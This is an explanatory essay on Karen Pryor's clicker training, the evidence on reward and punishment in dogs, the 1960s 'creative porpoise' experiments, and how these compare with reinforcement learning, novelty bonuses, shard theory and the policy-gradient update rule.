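# Karen Pryor's animal training as a guide to reinforcement learning in AI alignment

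## Pryor's training method and the evidence for it

Karen Pryor (1932–2025) was an American animal trainer and writer. She trained dolphins at a marine park in Hawaii in the 1960s and explained her method to the general public in *Don't Shoot the Dog* (1984). She also popularized clicker training, in which a trainer marks a good action with a click and then gives the animal food. AI developers also train their systems with rewards. Some writers on LessWrong, an online forum with much discussion of AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), have turned to animal trainers for ideas about how rewards affect a learner. Few of them use Pryor directly. Two LessWrong posts are devoted to her book, and in one of them, *Notes from "Don't Shoot the Dog"* (2021), Julia Wise read it for advice on raising children.

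### From dolphins to clickers

Whole Dog Journal's *Karen Pryor*, a 2013 profile and interview, describes how Pryor came to animal training more or less by accident. In 1963 her husband was a partner in Sea Life Park, an oceanarium about to open on Oahu. Three months before the opening, the park had ten dolphins, no show, and a training manual that a psychology student had based on B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning (learning in which the consequences of a behavior change how often it occurs). The staff found the manual impenetrable. Pryor, whose only experience was with the family dog and a Welsh pony, managed to apply it, and the shows opened on time.

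A dolphin swims away when it dislikes what a trainer is doing, so Pryor had to offer her dolphins something they wanted. She used fish, and a whistle that the dolphins could hear under water. In this method, called positive reinforcement, the trainer gives the learner something it wants after a behavior so that the behavior becomes more frequent.

Others developed the principles Pryor used. In the 1930s, Skinner described how rats would press a lever to hear a click that they had earlier heard along with food. Two of his students, Marian and Keller Breland, applied the idea outside the laboratory in the 1940s. They founded a company that trained animals for advertisements and shows, and coined the term "bridging stimulus" for the whistle or click. In a 1951 article in *Scientific American*, Skinner advised readers to train a dog by sounding a toy cricket and then feeding it. *Applied behavior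 analysis and the zoo* traces the technique from Skinner through the Brelands to Pryor, and credits her with making it popular. Pryor and three other trainers first presented the clicker publicly in 1992, at a meeting of behavior analysts, according to *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior* (Pryor and Chase, 2014).

### How the method works

A click means nothing to a dog at first. The trainer clicks and gives food several times, until the dog expects food when it hears the click. The click is now a marker, a brief signal that food will follow. Nobody has settled how many pairings this takes. Pryor thought two or three were enough, while experimenters often use twenty.

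The trainer then waits for the wanted behavior and clicks while it is happening. Pryor explains why with the example of a jumping dolphin. The trainer cannot give it a fish in mid-air, so the fish arrives late. After enough repetitions the dolphin will connect jumping with fish, but it cannot tell whether the height, the arch or the splash earned the fish. A whistle at the right instant marks the part the trainer liked. Computer scientists call this problem credit assignment, which means working out which of many earlier actions, or which internal computations, earned a reward.

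Even a short delay between response and reward can greatly impair learning. Pryor and Chase cite a 1948 experiment in which a half-second delay could leave little or no learning. *Clicker Training Accelerates Learning of Complex Behaviors but Reduces Discriminative Abilities* (Paredes-Ramos, Diaz-Morales and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that needed a median of 580 trials to learn a discrimination when their food came five seconds late. Rats that also got an immediate signal during the wait needed about 20.

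Most useful behaviors never occur in complete form, so the trainer builds them by shaping, which means rewarding closer and closer approximations. The steps have to be small. Pryor tells of a father who took away his son's motorcycle until the boy's grades improved. When they rose from Fs and Ds to Ds and Cs, the father decided this was not enough, and the boy stopped working altogether.

Once the behavior is reliable, the trainer adds a cue, such as a word or a hand signal, and rewards the behavior only after the cue. The behavior is under cue control (psychologists say "stimulus control") when the animal performs it on cue and not otherwise. Uncued performances fade because they no longer bring a reward, a process called extinction.

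The last step is to keep the learned behavior going, which Pryor advises doing by rewarding it only now and then, at unpredictable moments. She compares this to a slot machine, which would soon bore its players if it paid a dime for every nickel. In clicker training, food still follows every click, but the trainer clicks only some performances. While an animal is still learning, Pryor rewards every adequate attempt, and a randomized trial by Cimarelli and colleagues gives some support for that. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* (2026) reports that dogs rewarded 60 percent of the time during clicker training learned no faster than dogs rewarded every time. They also became more "pessimistic", meaning that they responded to an ambiguous signal as if they expected less from it.

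### Eight ways to end a behavior

The title of Pryor's book comes from its fourth chapter, on getting rid of behavior one does not want. She holds that everything people try falls under one of eight methods:

1. Shoot the animal, or otherwise get rid of it.
2. Punish it.
3. Use negative reinforcement: stop something unpleasant when the animal does what is wanted.
4. Let the behavior undergo extinction.
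5. Train an incompatible behavior.
6. Put the behavior on cue, then never give the cue.
7. Shape the absence of the behavior, by rewarding anything else the animal does.
8. Change the motivation.

*The Eight Ways of Changing Behavior* (2009), which adapts the chapter for her organization's website, calls methods 1 to 4 the "bad fairies" and the rest the "good fairies". It concedes that shooting the animal "definitely works".

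Training an incompatible behavior means rewarding the animal for something it cannot do at the same time as the unwanted behavior. In Pryor's example, which Time's *8 influence techniques* quotes, the owner of a dog that begs at the table trains it to lie in the dining-room doorway during meals. The dog cannot be in the doorway and at the table at once, so the begging ends without the owner trying to stop it directly.

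Putting the behavior on cue sounds perverse, since the trainer begins by rewarding the very thing that he or she wants to be rid of. Take a dog that barks all night. The owner teaches it to bark for food at the word "speak", and gives nothing for barking at other times. The dog learns that barking without the word does not pay, and the owner then stops saying the word. Pryor calls this the dolphin trainer's most elegant method. It depends entirely on good cue control, and on the barking having no other reward, which for a lonely dog may not be true. (Inoculation prompting, a technique for language models, also asks for an unwanted behavior during training so that it appears less when nobody asks.)

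Changing the motivation addresses the reason for the behavior. If the dog barks because it is bored and alone, the owner can exercise it by day or let it sleep indoors, and no new habit has to compete with the old one. But the owner must know why the dog barks, because a remedy based on a wrong guess won't change the behavior.

### The case against punishment, and the limits of reward

Punishment here means an unpleasant consequence meant to make a behavior less frequent. Pryor objects to it mostly for practical reasons. Punishment is easy to mistime. An owner who calls a dog and hits it when it finally comes has punished it for coming. Punishment also teaches the animal when it can be punished. A dog that behaves on the leash, where its owner may jerk it, often misbehaves once it is loose, because it takes the absence of a jerk to mean that the behavior is now allowed. Finally, punishment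 discourages animals from trying new behaviors. Pryor told Whole Dog Journal that a punished animal stops trying to learn and "will just try to stay out of trouble".

Wise doubts Pryor's claim that punishment must be far more consistent than reward to work at all. She points out that most adults avoid crime without expecting to be caught every time. That seems right, although adults, unlike dogs, can also be told the rule and the reason for it.

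Pryor did not think reward could do everything either. People and horses form hierarchies and compete for status, and she judged such needs "too complex to be either met or overridden by planned arrangements of reinforcement", at least in the long run. She was also impatient with clumsy practitioners, and called some shaping programs in the psychological literature cruel and unusual punishment.

### Trials of the clicker

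Trainers are much more confident in the clicker than the evidence warrants. In *Function matters*, Dorey and Cox (2018) reviewed five studies and found that adding a click gave no advantage in four. In the fifth, the animals also heard a tone after each mistake, so the improvement may not have come from the click.

Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, ran the most careful set of tests, using untrained shelter puppies 8 to 22 weeks old. They randomly assigned each puppy to receive food alone, a click followed by food, or the spoken sound "chee" followed by food. In the first experiment, 89 puppies learned to sit for longer and longer periods. Puppies given food alone held the sit significantly longer than those that heard "chee", while the clicker puppies fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. In the second, another 75 puppies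 learned to touch a cone while the trainer stood farther and farther away, up to almost six meters. In the third, another 90 learned to touch particular blocks in a row of five. Neither the second nor the third experiment showed a significant difference between the methods. The samples were large enough to detect medium or large effects, but the experiments could have missed a small benefit.

In Pryor's defense, the food in these experiments came within about one to four seconds, and the tasks did not demand much precision. According to the mid-leap argument, the marker is valuable when the reward must come late and the exact form of the behavior matters.

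Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of marker training for detection dogs*, came closer to those conditions. They taught 28 young Labradors to find an odor, sit, and face the box that held it, with a thrown ball as the reward. Half the dogs also heard a click about one second after a correct response. In both groups, the ball arrived more than three seconds after the response. The groups did not differ in the first stages of training. In the last stage, when the trainer had to stand back and the standard was strict, the clicker dogs needed 36 trials on average and the others 68. In the test that followed, both groups found the odor about equally often (94 and 98 percent), but the clicker dogs faced the box in 92 percent of trials, compared with 69 percent for the others.

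Some of the dogs trained without a marker mistakenly learned to look back at the trainer or to back away from the box to catch the ball, and one began lifting a paw. Each dog had done these things in the seconds before the ball arrived, so the ball rewarded them, which is a failure of credit assignment. The trainer knew which dogs were in which group, which weakens the evidence, but the pattern is what the theory predicts.

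Supporters sometimes cite *What's in a Click?* (Pfaller-Sadovsky, Hurtado-Parrado and colleagues, 2020), a meta-analysis that reviewed 34 studies and pooled six of them, with 23 dogs, horses and goats in all. It found a medium effect of 0.77, on an index where 1 means that the animals' scores during training did not overlap with their scores before it. Because the comparison was with a period of no training, the result supports clicker training as a whole but doesn't show whether the click adds anything to the food.

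### Trials of punishment

Evidence on punishment is harder to get, partly for ethical reasons, and most of it is observational. *Assessing affective states in domestic dogs through judgment bias tasks* covers two such studies. In a study of 92 dogs, those from schools that used aversive methods showed more signs of stress in class and more pessimistic responses than those from reward-based schools. In a study of 100 dogs in matched pairs, those whose owners used two or more aversive methods were slower to approach a spot that might or might not hold food. Neither design can rule out that harsher owners differ in other ways or have more difficult dogs.

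China, Mills and Cooper (2020), in *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, compared three groups of 21 dogs. Trainers nominated by collar manufacturers taught one group with shock collars and another without, and reward-focused trainers taught the third. The dogs in the reward-focused group obeyed "come" and "sit" more often at the first command, and responded faster than the collar group. However, this group had different trainers and was trained in a different season, and the researchers had not assigned the dogs to it at random. The trial also measured obedience to two commands, whereas most of the owners had sought help because their dogs chased things.

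In *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods*, Johnson and Wynne (2024) studied chasing itself, and their result favors the shock collar. They randomly assigned dogs to three groups and trained them to stop chasing a fast lure at the word "banana". One group got a shock if it reached the lure. The other two got food for coming back to a bowl, one with the lure at full speed from the start and one with a lure that began stationary. Nineteen dogs finished, but the researchers excluded two that had needed more than the permitted 20 shocks. All six remaining collar dogs stopped chasing within two sessions and passed the first three tests. The fourth test used a new field and a new lure, and the paper reports its results inconsistently. According to the abstract, 67 percent of these dogs chased the lure, but according to the results section, four of the six succeeded.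 None of the 11 food-trained dogs passed any test. The collar dogs yelped when shocked, but the researchers saw few other signs of distress.

DeLeeuw and Williams (2026), in *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods*, count this as the only published randomized trial on the question. They object that it was small, that the collar group had an extra training session with the lure, and that nobody checked how much the dogs wanted the food. The result is still awkward for Pryor, because running to a bowl is incompatible with chasing a lure, so the food groups in effect tested one of her "good fairies", and it failed. A defender can reasonably reply, as Johnson and Wynne do, that five days is too short and that the dogs found the chase more rewarding than the food. But Pryor also told Whole Dog Journal that punishment "rarely makes a bit of difference", which looks too strong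 for a dangerous, strongly motivated behavior. Her warnings about punishment's side effects have better support.

### When instinct wins

The Brelands had already seen a failure that better timing could not fix. "The Misbehavior of Organisms" (1961) describes animals that learned a task for food and then got worse at it. A raccoon learned to drop a coin into a container, but when it had two coins to deposit, it held on to them and rubbed them together, sometimes for minutes, although this delayed its meal. Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank and did it eagerly for weeks, but then began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually they took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and making them hungrier did not help.

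Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs. The Brelands concluded that the animals associated the coins so closely with food that they had started to treat them as food. The Brelands named this effect instinctive drift. The trainers had not changed the reward or what earned it, but the animals' instincts still drew them away from the rewarded behavior. This limits training more than a badly timed click does.

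### Reinforcement learning

Computer scientists took the word "reinforcement" from psychology. Reinforcement learning means training a program by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The score is called the reward. A negative reward is machine learning's counterpart of punishment, though it acts on a network's internal numbers and need not hurt anything. The policy is the rule that sets how likely each action is in each situation. In a neural network, the policy consists of the weights, the many numbers that turn an input into an output, and training adjusts them. A program learning chess might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no reward for individual moves. After a win, a simple training procedure makes every move the program played, including blunders, somewhat more likely in the same position. It therefore takes a great many games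 for training to separate the moves that help the program win from those that merely occurred in games it won.

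## The 1960s porpoise experiments: rewarding new behavior

A trainer who shapes a behavior knows roughly what the final behavior should look like. At Sea Life Park in the 1960s, however, Pryor and her colleagues rewarded two dolphins for behaviors that nobody had chosen in advance, and both animals began producing new ones, some very odd. Pryor, Richard Haag and Joseph O'Reilly described the second case in a 1969 paper, *The Creative Porpoise*. It is far from clear that the trainers rewarded novelty itself, although psychologists often cite the paper as proof that this is possible.

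### Malia's shows

Malia was a rough-toothed dolphin, a species new to Pryor and to many others in the oceanarium world, as she recalls in *Creative Dolphins* (2020). The experiment began as showmanship. *The Creative Dolphin Climbs the Semiotic Scaffolding* (Guddemi, 2023), retelling the story from Pryor's 1975 memoir, says the trainers thought their show had become too slick. They decided to let the audience watch the first step in training a dolphin, which is to reward something the animal happens to do until it does it on purpose.

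Malia came into the tank expecting a cue and got none. She slapped her tail on the water, as annoyed dolphins do, and the trainers gave her a fish. She slapped it again, got another fish, and went on slapping for the rest of the show.

The next audience also had to see the first step in training a new behavior, so the trainers stopped rewarding the tail slap. Malia kept slapping for a while, grew angry, then threw herself out of the water and landed on her side. The trainers rewarded that instead. They continued like this for fourteen shows over three days, and by then they were running out of ordinary dolphin behaviors to reward.

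In the fifteenth show Malia picked up speed, rolled onto her back, and coasted about 15 feet with her tail in the air. When coasting brought no reward in the next show, she tried a few other things and then made an arching leap upside down. Over the next few weeks she swam in corkscrews and, while upside down, drew long curved lines in the silt on the tank floor with her dorsal fin.

### Hou's sessions

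Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist studying dolphins at the institute next door, was fascinated. He urged Pryor to repeat the procedure with another dolphin and keep proper records, and the US Office of Naval Research paid for the work. The second dolphin, Hou, was a young female of the same species who had never performed in public.

Three people watched each session: the trainer, an observer above the water, and another behind the glass wall of the tank. They talked over headsets, and a single tape recorded their comments and the trainer's whistle, which served as the marker. The plan was to reward a new type of response in each session. As Pryor and Chase quote it, the 1969 paper counted as novel "any movement that was not part of the normal swimming action of the animal". This loose definition left much to the trainer's judgment in the second or so before the whistle had to sound.

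Hou learned more slowly than Malia. She usually opened a session with whatever had been rewarded in the last one, and when that failed she tried other behaviors that had been rewarded earlier. Then she fell into a fixed routine: she leapt in front of the trainer, entered the water upside down, righted herself, swam in a large circle and came back to leap again. She once did this 25 times in 12.5 minutes without a reward, then stopped and laid her head against the edge of the pool at the trainer's feet.

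The trainers broke their own rules. They shaped some behaviors to break up the circling, and might reward a shaped behavior once in the following session to stop it from fading. They also gave Hou fish she had not earned, without blowing the whistle. Bateson later complained of the "wretched trainer" who kept throwing fish, though he reported that the trainer said she would lose the porpoise otherwise. The trainer may well have been right, but the extra fish and the shaping make it harder to tell what Hou was learning from.

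In session 15 Hou tried three old behaviors without success, went back to circling, and slapped her tail. The trainer rewarded the slap, and she repeated it 17 times all over the tank. After a ten-minute break she came back visibly excited and began session 16 with twisting leaps. She added a mid-air somersault, which she performed 44 times, and mixed in an upside-down tail slap, a sideways tail swipe and an aerial spin. The observers counted eight behaviors, four of them new.

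Bateson then proposed a stricter rule, under which the trainer would reward only one type of new response per session. Visser (2003), in *Gregory Bateson on Deutero-Learning and Double Bind*, reports that Hou learned this too. She circled less but showed more frustration and aggression. The experiment ended when her behavior became so complex that the observers could no longer reliably tell one movement from another or describe what they saw.

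Accounts of the details differ. Pryor and Chase give 32 sessions in one place and 33 in another. Visser says the experiment ended after 32 sessions, but also that Hou learned the stricter rule in sessions 17 to 36. Pryor and Chase also say the burst came on the 16th day of training. They probably meant the 16th session, since Hou had two or three sessions a day.

A more important question is whether Hou's new behaviors were new to rough-toothed dolphins or only to Hou. According to Visser, nobody had seen four of them in this species before, but Pryor and Chase write that Hou, unlike Malia, stayed within the species' normal range. The 1969 paper's description of session 16 does not settle the question, because it refers to responses that "had not been seen before" without specifying whether this means in Hou or in the species.

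Both animals stayed inventive and became a nuisance. They opened gates and let each other out. Hou learned to leap the partitions between tanks, and Malia once skidded across six feet of wet pavement to tap a trainer on the ankle with her snout.

### Learning to learn

Bateson thought he had seen what he already called deutero-learning, or learning to learn. In 1942 he had written about laboratory animals that become "test-wise": after a series of experiments, they learn each new task faster than a fresh animal would. He distinguished this from simpler learning, in which an animal learns that one particular response is rewarded.

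Hou's case interested him because the two kinds conflicted. Within a session, whatever had just earned a fish would earn another, so she was right to repeat it, but at the start of the next session that lesson was wrong. In an unpublished manuscript that Guddemi reproduces, Bateson concluded that only a series of sessions contained the information Hou needed. "You can't discover that from a single session", he told an audience in 1980. On this reading, the dolphins had learned that no session is like the one before.

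The argument is sound about what information the dolphins had, but it does not establish that they used it. Bateson himself wrote that nobody should assume the animals had used all the data available to them, and suggested that every case of learning to learn might come down to a change in the animal's "patterns of search". A dolphin that had merely become restless, and tried more things when fish stopped coming, would look much like one that had grasped the rule.

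### Did the trainers reward novelty?

In *The Creative Porpoise Revisited*, Holth (2012) reexamined the 1969 paper and found it a questionable basis for the claim that novelty can be directly reinforced. The alternative explanation is that Hou produced new behavior without learning anything about novelty. As every animal trainer knows, when a behavior is no longer rewarded, the animal's behavior becomes more varied at first, even as it does less of what used to work. Hou's trainer began each session by withdrawing the reward for whatever had worked last time, which gave Hou a reason to vary her behavior, and then rewarded some of what she did.

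Old behaviors also tend to come back when a recent one stops earning rewards, which psychologists call resurgence. Epstein (1987), in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*, lists the 1969 paper among the evidence for it. Resurgence fits Hou's first fifteen sessions, when she kept returning to behaviors that had once earned fish. It could also help produce new behavior, because an animal with several old behaviors competing may combine two of them.

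The burst in session 16 is harder to explain this way. Hou had experienced failure in every earlier session and mostly responded by circling. She had also just been rewarded 17 times for the tail slap, yet she opened session 16 with twisting leaps, before any behavior had gone unrewarded since that day's break. A dolphin that varied only in response to failure should have started with the tail slap. Still, this is one session by one animal, after two weeks or less of shaping and free fish, with no second dolphin trained differently for comparison.

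### Pigeons that had to vary

Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer made the missing comparison in 1985, with pigeons. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) describes the experiments in detail. A pigeon made eight pecks across two keys, which allowed 256 different sequences. It got food only if its sequence differed from each of its most recent ones, such as the previous five under a requirement called Lag 5. When Page and Neuringer raised the lag from 5 to 50, the share of different sequences rose until Lag 25 and then dipped slightly.

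Irregular food makes animals more variable in any case, so the researchers used a yoked control to test whether it explained the birds' variation. In the yoked condition, a bird got food on the same schedule that it or another bird had earned earlier, whatever sequence it pecked. Birds in this condition mostly repeated themselves, so the effect comes from requiring variation and not from irregular food alone.

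Nergaard and Holth accept the finding but not the usual explanation, because the yoked bird differs from the other in a second way. Under Lag 5, a sequence that has just earned food stops earning it for a while, so the bird repeatedly experiences a small extinction of its most recent success. A yoked bird can keep getting food for the same sequence. The control therefore does not show whether the pigeons learned to be variable or whether the schedule kept weakening the strongest sequence, so that a weaker one took its place. Armando Machado had proposed a mechanism of the latter kind, which does not require a general tendency to vary that food could strengthen.

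In an experiment by Morris, pigeons had to produce four-peck sequences that differed from their previous two. Fewer than 32 percent of sequences qualified when the birds could peck freely, compared with about 75 percent when they had to pause for two seconds after every peck. Longer sequences also made the task easier, although they make a particular sequence harder to learn. Alcohol disrupted animals that had to repeat a sequence but had little effect on those that had to vary their sequences.

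Neuringer takes this as evidence that the animals have something like an internal random generator, and that remembering their earlier pecks only hinders them. This is plausible because a bird choosing among the 256 sequences at random would repeat one of its last five only about 2 percent of the time, and one of its last fifty about 18 percent of the time. It could therefore collect most of the food at Lag 50 without remembering anything. Nergaard and Holth conclude instead that variability behaves too differently from force, speed or other features of a response for the same account of reinforcement to cover it.

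The dispute may not matter much to a trainer, since both sides agree that reinforcing variation produces more of it. It matters for the dolphins because behaving randomly would have worked less well for them than for pigeons. Pryor's rule, as Kuczaj and Eskelinen quote it from her memoir, was that "only things which have not been previously reinforced are reinforceable". Under that rule, at least as she stated it, a behavior that had been reinforced once could never be reinforced again, whereas a pigeon's old sequences become valid again after a while.

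### Later studies of the "innovate" cue

Trainers have since taught many animals to do something different on request, usually when given a hand signal. The newer studies include more animals than the original, but they have a different purpose, which is to measure how much individuals vary.

*Killer whale innovation* (2022) tested nine killer whales aged 5 to 28, five at SeaWorld Texas and four at Marineland in France. Each whale had three to eight test sessions, and the researchers used only the first three so they could compare the animals fairly.

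In *Training the Concept of Innovate in Dolphins*, Yeater, Dudzinski and colleagues (2024) tested twelve bottlenose dolphins in Honduras, seven males and five females, aged from 7 to about 30. Trainers had been teaching the cue there on and off since 2005, and the dolphins' experience with it ranged from less than a year to more than seven. The researchers adapted four measures from a test of human creativity: how many different behaviors a dolphin produced before repeating itself, how much the behaviors differed in type and energy, how elaborate they were, and whether any were original. The dolphins varied on all four. Several invented behaviors during the tests, and dolphins with less experience performed fewer innovations.

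We would expect that last result if the animals gradually learn what to do when given the signal. But the evidence is weak because nobody had assigned the dolphins different amounts of training or systematically recorded how much they received, and the experienced animals may have differed in other ways. Neither study includes a yoked group, so neither can settle the point Holth raised.

A smaller project suggests that trainers may not need to ask for novelty. Van Steyn, Koepke and Reiss (2019), in *An Analysis of Innovate Training in Bottlenose Dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)*, examined the records of two dolphins at the National Aquarium in Baltimore. The dolphins only had to perform a different behavior, not a new one, but new behaviors appeared anyway. Pryor and Chase mention a similar case in budgerigars, which had to make calls unlike their last few. Most of the birds altered and recombined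 calls they already had, but one met the requirement by pecking on the chamber wall.

### The experiment as a reinforcement learning problem

Malia's task would be difficult for a program whose policy takes in only the present scene (the tank, the trainer, the missing cue), because the reward depends on what happened earlier, which the scene doesn't show. The scene looks the same at the start of session 5 and session 6, so a fixed policy gives the tail slap the same probability both times, even though it earns a reward in session 5 and none in session 6.

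Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that the current state includes everything that affects the next reward (the Markov property). Malia's task satisfies this assumption only if the state also includes a list of the behaviors the trainers have already rewarded. The program therefore needs a memory, or an input that provides this list.

Three simple learners show what the memory is worth. Give each of them 20 possible behaviors, and let every session use up one.

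| Learner | First attempt in session 2 | First attempt in session 15 | After session 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last rewarded behavior | Always fails | Always fails | Always fails |
| Chooses at random from the 20 | Pays 95 percent of the time | Pays 30 percent of the time | Never pays |
| Follows the rule "do something not yet paid" | Always pays | Always pays | Pays only if it can invent a 21st |

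In the early sessions, Hou resembled the learner that repeats. A random learner does well at first and then does worse, because by session 15 fourteen of its 20 behaviors no longer earn a reward. Malia's trainers had similarly few behaviors left to reward after fourteen shows, which is when she began to invent new ones. Her inventiveness fits the rule-following learner, although a dolphin that just searched increasingly widely could have done the same.

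Ordinary training does not teach a program that repeats rewarded behavior to try something new each session. Each reward makes the behavior it followed more likely, but the next session requires a different one. To learn this, a program would need a memory that carries over between sessions, and its training would have to score it over whole series of sessions, so that it gets better at using that memory. This is close to what Bateson meant by deutero-learning. It is also why a LessWrong comment cites the experiment in the debate about what a reward changes in a learner.

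Programmers also reward novelty. A program that gets a reward only for finishing a maze may never find the exit, so its designers add a small bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. A common formula is β/√N, where β sets the size of the bonus and N counts the program's visits to that state so far. The first visit earns β, the fourth β/2, and the hundredth β/10. Under Pryor's rule, an animal received either the full reward or none, whereas the bonus for a familiar state shrinks but never reaches zero.

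Designers usually add the bonus to make the program explore, and hope it will end up with a good route through the maze that it can repeat every time. But Pryor's trainers wanted the novelty itself. The bonus also relies on a separate piece of code to keep the count, so the policy does not have to represent what is new. In many programs, the policy just follows the bonus from one part of the maze to the next as training changes the weights.

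Both methods require someone to decide when two situations or behaviors count as the same. This is trivial in a maze with numbered squares, but video game screens rarely repeat exactly, so designers have to count similar screens together. Hou's observers had to decide which leaps and twists counted as the same, and eventually they were unable to.

A similar decision arises in training language models, which tend to keep giving much the same answer after training on quality alone. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model write several answers to each prompt and used a trained classifier to sort them by meaning, so that a change of wording did not count as a new answer. An answer scored well if it was both good and unlike the others. In creative writing and similar tasks, the resulting models gave better and more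 novel answers than models trained on quality alone. They also solved more competition mathematics problems, both on a single attempt and over several.

This resembles the pigeons' task more than Malia's. The model generates each answer without access to the others, so it cannot follow a rule about avoiding them. It can only spread its probability over more kinds of answer, just as a pigeon would earn most of its food by pecking at random.

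## What a reward changes: animals compared with neural networks

In *Notes from "Don't Shoot the Dog"*, Julia Wise applies Pryor's book to parenting and stresses how often people train one another without meaning to. When a child screams for candy in a store and the parent gives in, the candy reinforces the screaming, and the silence that follows reinforces giving in. Pryor considered the effect on the parent more powerful. Wise answers people who find behavioral methods cold by saying that parents reinforce behavior all day anyway and might as well notice what they are doing.

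Alex Flint's *Follow-up to Julia Wise on "Don't Shoot The Dog"* (2021) is favorable to the book but expresses unease about using training on people. A person who praises a housemate to get the chores done is partly thinking about the training. A housemate who notices will start thinking about the training too and wonder whether it is good for them. Worse, past training has shaped the judgment the housemate would use to decide whom to trust. Flint has no answer to this, except that it is a frightening way to look at the world and that people can choose another.

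Flint is more cheerful about learning itself. Pryor reports that dogs romp and horses prance when they work out what earns the click, and Flint suspects that they are celebrating the learning rather than the food. If so, joy is a sign that the training works. But Flint warns that a trainer who only teaches may stop learning from the animal, which would be a failure of respect.

Neither post is about AI, but others have compared training a model to training an animal. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes building ChatGPT as "more similar to training a dog than to ordinary programming", though it calls the analogy imperfect. OpenAI meant only that its models learn their behavior from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. In Scientific American's *How Understanding Animals Can Help Us Maximize Artificial Intelligence*, a former animal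 trainer advises developers to look for accidental signals in their training. For example, if the oven buzzer goes off whenever the owner says "sit", the dog will treat the buzzer as a cue as well.

### An argument about behaviorism

A comment thread about shard theory connects Pryor's book more directly to AI. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed this theory, which holds that each reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. A learner therefore ends up with many separate influences on its decisions ("shards"), each active in situations like those in which it formed. In an example from CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a friend's smile is a reward that strengthens whatever thought preceded it, such as the decision to tell a joke.

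*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) translates this into a claim about neural networks. A shard would be a fairly independent part of the network that produces some behavior rewarded in the past. It would become active in situations similar to those where that behavior was rewarded, and compete with other parts over the next action. The claim could be false, since each reward might instead adjust the whole network a little and leave no separable parts. The evidence was mixed when the post appeared. Researchers had found fairly independent circuits in language models, but the circuits in a well-studied image-recognition network were tightly intertwined.

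A footnote to the post contains the joke that shard theorists are "reinventing behaviourism, except this time programming agents for which it is true". One form of behaviorism explains an animal's behavior by stimuli, responses and the animal's history of reinforcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Skinner's work is the fullest expression of this form.

One commenter, who admitted to having read about behaviorism for a few minutes, objected that it was obviously false. The commenter understood behaviorism to say that a person who burns a hand on a stove becomes less likely to touch stoves. In the commenter's own account, the burn triggers credit assignment in the brain, which weakens the decisions and thoughts that seem responsible. The brain can only work with its own current state, not with what really happened, so people who somehow believed they were riding a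 bicycle when the pain came would become averse to bicycles and not to stoves.

Another commenter replied by citing Pryor, who calls her approach behaviorist but often writes about what animals understand. Once an animal has learned three or four cues, she says, it seems to grasp that signals matter in general, and later cues take much less work to teach. She also filmed an Arabian mare learning to prick her ears on command. The mare clearly knew that a click meant grain and that her ears were involved, but not what she had to do with them. She rotated them one at a time, flopped both out sideways like a rabbit's, and finally brought both forward. After that earned a click, the mare had no more trouble.

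The mare's behavior does not prove that animals understand their training, because earlier clicks for ear movements would have made her move her ears more even without such understanding. But the second commenter is right about Pryor and right that not every behaviorist ignores the mind, since Skinner counted thoughts as a kind of behavior. The first commenter concedes that this view is closer to the truth, but objects that it doesn't explain what thoughts are made of.

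Skinner's view that thinking is behavior is almost literally correct for many language models. They write out their reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning usually treats each word of the reasoning as an action, just like each word of the answer.

### The update rule

How far a reward reaches beyond outward behavior depends on the rule that changes the weights. The simplest policy-gradient rule is:

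Δθ = α(R − b)∇log π(a|s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the program took, and π(a|s) is the probability of that action under the program's policy. θ stands for the weights and Δθ for the change in them. The gradient, ∇log π(a|s), measures how quickly the logarithm of that probability changes as each weight increases. R is the reward, b is a baseline, often the average reward, and the learning rate α scales the size of the step. The update makes the action more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

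Suppose a program has a single weight, z, and can either sit or stand. It sits with probability p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so at z = 0 it sits half the time. Let α = 1 and b = 0, and let sitting earn a reward of 1. The gradient for sitting is 1 − p, so the first rewarded sit adds 0.5 to z and raises p from 0.50 to 0.62. The second adds 0.38 and raises p to 0.71.

The reward is only a multiplier in this rule. The gradient determines which weights change, and it depends on the computations the network performed. This partly supports the first commenter. If a network mistook a stove for a bicycle and reached for it, a penalty would weaken its tendency to reach for what it took to be bicycles. But the penalty would also change the weights that led it to misread the stove. Every weight that influenced the action changes in proportion to its influence, whether or not it contributed to the mistake,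 and this includes weights that affected only irrelevant details of the action. The Labradors that learned to back away from the box had a similar credit assignment problem.

### Reward and punishment in the formula

Under this rule, rewarding sitting and punishing standing have the same effect on average, although the distinction between reward and punishment is very important to Pryor. Suppose the program now gets 0 for sitting and −1 for standing. Sitting changes nothing. The gradient for standing is −p, and multiplying it by the reward of −1 increases z by p. At p = 0.5, each scheme adds 0.5 to z in half of the trials, an average of 0.25 per trial. The averages also match when sitting is rare or common, although the individual steps differ.

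| Chance of sitting | Reward of 1 for sitting | Reward of −1 for standing | Average change in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 in 10 percent of trials | +0.1 in 90 percent of trials | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 in 50 percent of trials | +0.5 in 50 percent of trials | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | +0.1 in 90 percent of trials | +0.9 in 10 percent of trials | 0.09 |

The second scheme is the first with 1 subtracted from every reward. Subtracting a constant from R has the same effect as raising b by the same amount, which doesn't change the average step. Pryor's practical objections to punishment are about its effects on an animal, such as making it reluctant to try anything new, and the formula has no term for those effects.

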